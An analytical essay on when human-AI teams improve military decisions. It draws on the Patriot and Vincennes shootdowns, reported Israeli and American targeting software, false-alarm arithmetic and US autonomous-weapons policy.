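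Central Command described the original error differently in its summary, which appears in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to Central Command, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre then wrongly designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Both accounts begin with a false missile report, but Hawley also explains how an order to prepare became an order to fire.

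Training made such mistakes more likely. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews. By 2002 its guidance made automatic mode the default, according to Kahn and colleagues, and its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them. He had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software.

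*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not hurry to install it because they doubted crews would run the system that long. Better training can complement better development but not replace it, because a crew trained to question the system would still struggle if developers did not know how crews used it.

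Greater human control could also keep Patriot from intercepting missiles in time. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept, so the restriction was never tested against an attack.

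Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions while the Navy favoured human ones, even though Patriot and Aegis offer similar automatic functions. Both services had disasters, so neither approach guarantees safety, but a handful of accidents in different wars, with different threats, cannot show which is safer. Their evidence that the Navy was cautious about its equipment includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster. The manual warns that identification equipment may fail, then tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply. Distrust of a machine can therefore lead a crew to shoot as well as to hold fire.

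### Gaza since 2023

Israel has used Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to identify people as suspected militants. The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds checking each target. Abraham reports that this check served mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

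The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the figures for people marked and for errors are both right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking only a target's sex would catch few of these errors. The figures do not show how many of those people the army attacked, or how many errors analysts caught by other means.

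Later reporting disputes part of this account. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Dwoskin for their doubts about the seconds-long reviews. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. A commander who permits attacks at 80% confidence has accepted that up to one target in five may be wrong, even if every analyst reviews the evidence carefully. Mistaken strikes would then result from policy, whereas Abraham's account attributes them to analysts approving names with hardly any scrutiny. Both could have happened, in different units or at different stages of the war.

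The reluctance of Israeli personnel in the experiments described earlier does not fit accounts of officers approving whatever a machine suggests, but those participants were not working through dozens of names a day. An independent inquiry would need records of what the software proposed, how long analysts spent on each proposal and what else they checked to settle the question, just as the Vincennes investigators needed the ship's tapes.

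### Iran, 2026

American forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, according to reporting by Manson that Kahn and colleagues cite. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, a task that once took hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time.

The number of targets struck is evidence of speed, but it does not show how many of those targets were correct, or how many targets American forces would have struck without Maven. A military with many aircraft and a long list of targets prepared before the war could also attack quickly. Separating Maven's effect from these other causes would require knowing which targets it helped to find and how long each stage of the process took.

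A different tool may have protected American aircrews. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, describes software that took top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats, converted it to a lower classification and sent it to aircrews and drone operators. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that this took two or three seconds, instead of the 20 to 30 minutes people needed. People supervised the process but no longer handled each step.

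A drone flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than 80 miles during a 25-minute delay, so it could enter the range of a newly detected missile battery, and plausibly be shot down, before its operators heard about the battery. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but he gave the senators no figures in the testimony that Seck reports. To count saved aircraft, analysts would have to estimate which ones Iran would otherwise have hit. Iranian fire had still brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft by the time he testified.

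The tool mainly delivered information faster, and crews still had to decide how to respond. Its use is better evidence for automating a slow administrative step than for following an AI's advice about what to attack. The risk also differed from that of target selection, since a needless warning might make a crew take a longer route, while a wrong target might kill civilians.

Maven's wide use does not show that it caused any particular mistaken strike. Old intelligence, a wrong coordinate, a weapon that missed or a commander's own judgement could each cause one. To attribute a strike to Maven, an inquiry would have to trace it to a specific output and establish that people relied on that output. It would also have to check whether the software had correctly processed bad information, because replacing the software would not fix the information.

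### Faster targeting and restraint

Even lawful recommendations could make a war more destructive. The laws of war don't require an army to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky explains that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike everything the law allows. He and Shany argue that software lets armies find and strike more of these targets, which weakens what they call the principle of restraint.

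The danger is greatest when the two sides are so hostile that moral and practical concerns no longer restrain them. The slow pace of human intelligence work may then be one of the few remaining limits on attacks. The rule of proportionality offers only partial protection. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but a thousand attacks could each pass that test and together destroy much of a city.

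The main reply is that better identification may spare civilians, a possibility Shereshevsky accepts. Whether it reduces the total harm depends on two quantities:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, or 2,000 in all. If software halves the average but the army carries out three times as many strikes, 3,000 civilians die. The software would reduce civilian deaths only if the army carried out fewer than twice as many strikes. This calculation leaves out whether more strikes might shorten or prolong the war.

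A longer target list also does not necessarily lead to more strikes. An army short of aircraft or bombs may use the list to choose targets farther from civilians, while one that has plenty of both and lacks only targets is more likely to carry out more attacks. The argument about restraint therefore depends on whether the army was short of weapons or targets.

As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany discuss a stricter rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only in attacks on high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians. An army could also avoid the rule by claiming that its analysts had found the target themselves, unless it had to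 record how each target was identified.

### Errors that leave no record

Investigators usually study a decision because it went badly. They reconstructed the Vincennes engagement almost second by second, but did not count how often Aegis crews had correctly let airliners pass. Without that number, nobody can calculate an error rate. Patriot is a partial exception because the number of sorties is known, but many of those aircraft may never have flown near a battery, while others may have passed several.

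Prevented errors are even harder to count. When an operator stops Patriot from firing at a friendly aircraft, there is no wreckage, and the operator may never learn what the aircraft was. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such close calls in 1991. If the Army had counted them, it could have estimated how often the system was wrong and how often its crews caught the mistake. By contrast, officials have an incentive to publicise successes, and they can do so without releasing the data.

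A record also cannot show what the same people would have done without the system. A cruiser without Aegis might have detected Flight 655 later and had even less time to identify it, or its captain might have fired sooner because he was less confident that he could defend the ship. Patriot crews working entirely by hand might not have shot down either aircraft, but they might have let some of the nine missiles through.

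Armed forces could recover some of this information by logging every recommendation, the operator's response and the outcome, including the shots that operators stopped. The logs would still be incomplete for targets that nobody attacked. If an analyst rejects a proposed target and the army never learns who was in the building, it cannot tell whether the analyst corrected the software or overruled good advice.

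## Which conditions behind the civilian gains hold in war?

Military maintenance and supply meet most of the conditions behind the civilian gains. Approving targets meets few, and decisions in an international crisis meet almost none. Human-AI teams do best when people can learn from known answers, when new cases resemble the AI's training data, and when someone has measured the AI's error rate. People also need time and independent information to check the advice, and their mistakes have to differ from the AI's. Hospitals and factories also have no adversary trying to deceive the system.

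### Rare targets and false alarms

In an invented example, software examines 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it raises an alarm for 19 of the 20. Its specificity is also 95%, so it raises a false alarm for 49 of the other 980. The software classifies 95% of the objects correctly, but only 19 of its 68 alarms (28%) are for hostile objects.

The table shows the effect of having a person review the alarms. Both reviewers keep 95% of the true alarms and differ only in how many false alarms they reject.

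| | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Reviewer who rejects 80% of false alarms | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Reviewer who rejects 20% of false alarms | 18 | 39 | 32% |

Either reviewer would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack, but the second one adds very little protection.

How far to trust an alarm also depends on how many objects in the area are hostile. If 200 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the same software raises 190 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 83% of its alarms are right before anyone checks them. An operator who got used to that accuracy and then moved to an area with fewer hostile objects would trust the alarms there far too much.

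Breast screening copes with even rarer cases, because further tests usually clear the women whom radiologists wrongly call back. An army can do something similar by sending a drone for a second look, if it has a drone and enough time.

### Answers that arrive late or never

A mechanic who replaces a pump on software's advice can open the old pump and see whether it was failing. Nearly all the civilian experiments that gave people feedback also gave it after every case. A targeting officer may wait much longer for feedback, and images taken after a strike can show that a building was destroyed without showing who was inside.

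In the example, the better reviewer approves 28 alarms. If the army attacks all 28 objects and correctly identifies each one afterwards, the reviewer still learns nothing about the 40 rejected alarms or the 932 objects that raised none. The reviewer can therefore discover a wrong approval but not a wrong rejection, unless the rejected object is a launcher and fires. If the staff count every vehicle they destroy as hostile, even the wrong approvals will seem correct.

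Delayed feedback makes learning even harder. An analyst who hears three weeks later that a strike hit a decoy may not remember what made the image convincing. None of the military experiments described earlier tested how people learn under these conditions.

### Unfamiliar places and scarce data

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI tends to fail when the setting differs from its training data. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

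The flood example illustrates the risk but does not measure it. The press figures for Maven's accuracy come closer to a military test, but they don't separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. A better test would score one system on images from both the region that supplied its training data and a new region, with analysts judging both sets.

Some objects will be missing from the training data. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that software like that used in the Australian shooting experiments can classify an object only if its digital library includes that kind of object. An improvised weapon may therefore get no label or a wrong one.

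An enemy's most valuable weapons are often rare, and the enemy hides them. Probasco and colleagues add that the available data may be skewed, because some opponents avoid surveillance better than others and a single sensor can flood the system with reports from one area. Software trained on such data would have the most examples of the opponents who are easiest to observe.

Scarce examples also make the error rate uncertain. If testers have only 20 images of a launcher and the software detects it in 19, its measured sensitivity is 95%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, and even that range applies only if the launchers in the next war look like the ones in the test.

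### Deception and shared mistakes

Armies use camouflage and decoys to deceive each other, a problem radiologists don't face when they look for tumours. Suppose the enemy adds 20 decoys to the 1,000 objects, and the software flags them and the reviewer approves them as often as real targets. The better reviewer would then approve 18 real targets, 18 decoys and 10 other harmless objects. About 39% of the approved alarms would be real targets, compared with 65% without the decoys.

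Decoys do so much damage because they fool both the person and the software in the same way. Checking helps most when the reviewer has a different kind of information, such as a heat reading for a vehicle that the software recognised by shape, and helps less when the reviewer only looks at the same photograph again.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case of misleading agreement from Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in on his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers.

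The snipers and machine gunners may have been watching the same movement, in which case the second report added little. Suppose three reports are each right 80% of the time, and friend and enemy are equally likely. If the reports are independent and all three identify an enemy, they are right 98% of the time. If they all repeat one observation, they are still right only 80% of the time. Software that combines reports could worsen this problem by counting one observation several times, or reduce it by tracing each report to its origin.

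Ramos concludes that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean or high altitude. The case he presents is weak evidence for human judgement, because no AI took part and the human decision was wrong. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns also show that people and machines can misjudge aircraft in the sky, a supposedly simpler setting.

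An enemy can also adapt. Once it discovers that software overlooks vehicles under a certain kind of net, it can cover all its vehicles with those nets, and the software's earlier error rate no longer applies. Retraining the system on new battlefield data might help, but Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an enemy could manipulate those data. A system that keeps learning may also behave differently from the version testers certified.

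### Time to check

A commander who waits for better information can miss the chance to act. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40% of the relevant information, but that waiting for more than 70% often means deciding too late. A staff planning tomorrow's attack on a bridge can usually ask for another image, but a crew that has detected an incoming missile usually can't.

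Commanders may use up the time software saves if they respond by attacking more targets. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may still have had more than 86 seconds of review, since many teams could work at once and some targets were probably on lists before the war.

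In dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that AI is shortening the time between identifying and striking targets and leaving less room for human judgement. His warning is consistent with the laboratory evidence on time pressure, but nobody has published review times for individual strikes that would test it.

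People with a good view of the scene may not need the software's help. In the Australian shooting experiments, participants relied on what they saw themselves. The AI may therefore add the least in the conditions where checking it is easiest.

### From spare parts to crises

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They describe typical cases, so a particular unit or system could do better or worse.

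| Condition | Maintenance and supply | Image analysis | Target approval | Crisis decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers to learn from | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Almost never |
| Cases like the training data | Usually | Until the place or enemy changes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Measured error rate | Often possible | Possible on test images | Difficult | Almost impossible |
| Time and independent information | Usually | Often | Varies widely | Varies widely |
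| Partners with different errors | Likely | Less likely if both use one image | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Nobody deceiving the system | Usually | No | No | No |

Maintenance and supply look most like the civilian jobs. The Atlantic Council (2023), an American think tank, concluded from workshops and interviews that human-machine teams could cut costs and delays in logistics and administration. That is expert opinion, but armies could test it by comparing forecasts with what units used, as retailers have done with stocking software. Wartime demand is harder to predict because it may jump in ways that peacetime records don't include.

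Image analysis comes next because testers can build sets of images with known answers. An officer approving a target needs a correct label, but must also judge whether the target is lawful, how many civilians are nearby and whether the attack is worth the harm. Accuracy on images does not measure the quality of those judgements.

Crisis decisions are the least likely to show a measured team gain. Weather forecasters have a vast number of past cases and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Probasco and colleagues point out that there are at most hundreds of examples of political upheavals. They also cite research showing that few combat models, other than those based on physics, have been adequately validated.

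One suggestion is that software should report how often unrest followed similar warning signs in the past, instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising. A leader could then ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble the present one, though this doesn't solve the lack of data.

The stakes in war are also different in kind. According to CSET's summary of *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, technical failures could combine with human and strategic pressures to cause miscalculation and escalation. One side's attack on the other's AI systems could trigger failures that neither side expected. A human-AI team that usually judges crises better than leaders would alone could still be dangerous if its rare mistakes led to war.

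### Rank, responsibility and orders

Most civilian experiments tested one person with one AI, but a military decision often passes through several people of different ranks. More reviewers help only if they think independently and feel free to object. Suppose each of five officers has a 40% chance of noticing a bad recommendation. If they work independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice it. If four of them defer to the senior officer, the chance falls to 40%.

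Giving everyone a veto can also block sound recommendations. If five officers each independently objected to 10% of sound recommendations, the group would block 41% of them. A staff can avoid this by treating an objection as a reason for another check rather than an automatic stop.

Shared responsibility can weaken review even when nobody is afraid to speak up. An analyst may assume the commander will check the software's proposal, while the commander assumes the analyst already has. If two people each catch 60% of mistakes independently, together they catch 84%. If each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, less than the 60% one attentive reviewer would catch.

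AI can add to groupthink, in which people stop questioning a shared view, because everyone may start from the same recommendation. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war, the British Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook encouraging staff to challenge plans and use "red teams", groups whose job is to find weaknesses. Staff could use the same methods on AI advice, especially if the red team works without seeing the software's answer first.

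Orders may also determine how much people rely on a system, whatever their own view of it, as Army guidance did for Patriot crews. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that Israeli analysts checked targeting software's output extensively before October 2023, and that a policy change then loosened this oversight. One person quoted in them said "we put everything into automated systems". If that account is right, training individual analysts to be more sceptical would have done little unless the policy changed too.

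A good order can help people who lack the information to judge for themselves how much to trust a system. A headquarters that knows the false-alarm rate in each area could require a second sensor where hostile objects are rare and allow faster action where they are common. But a single order for both kinds of area would be wrong in at least one of them, and every crew there would repeat the mistake. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria for when units may use a system, and restrict or withdraw the system as conditions change.

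The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming also warns that good individual performance does not guarantee good team performance. Quandt endorses this point in *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the report, and gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position after pilots destroy a target there. If the enemy has already left, both groups need to change their aims. Software that still recommends the attack could be following its instructions correctly but be of no use to the team.

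### American rules on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain and NATO use similarly flexible wording. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

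Several parts of the directive address the conditions that civilian gains depend on. It requires realistic tests that give enough confidence that the weapon will work against enemies who adapt. Officials must monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for more testing. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off.

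Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before units receive them. A major change in the algorithm, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can require a new review. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are generally exempt from senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

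The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes software that only recommends targets or drafts plans, even if an officer approves the software's proposals within seconds. The directive calls for human judgement, but its policy section sets no minimum accuracy for the people exercising it. Both reviewers in the alarm example could therefore operate a compliant weapon, although one lets through four times as many false alarms as the other.

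On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to do so. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early October.

The dispute is partly about speed. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update that would clarify terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which people often confuse.

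A September 2026 memorandum on drone defences gives some idea of how the department approaches testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse another service's test results where commanders face the same threat, and may issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking their troops.

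Reusing results saves time if the conditions are the same. A system that worked over a desert base might raise many more false alarms near a city with civilian drones. The memorandum allows a repeat safety review when a material change creates new risk, so a repeat review for a new location depends on whether officials count the move as such a change.

### The advantages of military training

Soldiers may find it easier than doctors to learn when to trust an AI. They train together, rehearse the same task many times and follow set procedures, while many of the physicians in the first GPT-4 trial had little experience with such models. In exercises, soldiers can also find out whether the AI was right, which they can't do in combat. Ten runs of the alarm example would give a crew 680 alarms to judge, 490 of them false, and the organisers could explain every mistake.

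A commander can also require people to qualify before they use a system. Probasco and colleagues recommend classroom teaching, practical experience and, for software involved in lethal decisions, examinations. They also recommend certifying whole units, repeating the assessments often and appointing an AI safety officer to each unit. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* similarly recommends an officer who would record failures and report them to a higher authority. Units could then learn from these records about weaknesses that others have already found.

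Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode that recommends training with and without automation. Crews would then learn when to override a system and how to carry on if it fails. Practising without automation could also limit the possible loss of skill seen in the Polish colonoscopy study.

These are good reasons to expect better calibration, but they don't establish it. The West Point experiment could not show that training explained the cadets' lower error rate. Patriot crews also trained together and followed procedures, but they learned in drills to trust the software too much. Rehearsal makes people consistent, which helps only if the exercise resembles the war and the procedure is sound.

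Crews also need to know what the system does. Air University describes another paper, by Shannon Beers, on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes involving the software killed 346 people. Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals, so even professional pilots, who are among the most thoroughly drilled operators in civilian life, had no training in how to recognise or override it.

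An army could test the benefit of rehearsal by giving some crews extra practice with an AI's known weaknesses, then comparing how often those crews and others accept its right and wrong advice. The test should include kinds of failure that no crew has practised. If the extra practice helped only with familiar failures, it would still be useful in maintenance and supply, but it would protect less against an enemy who keeps inventing new ways to make the AI fail.
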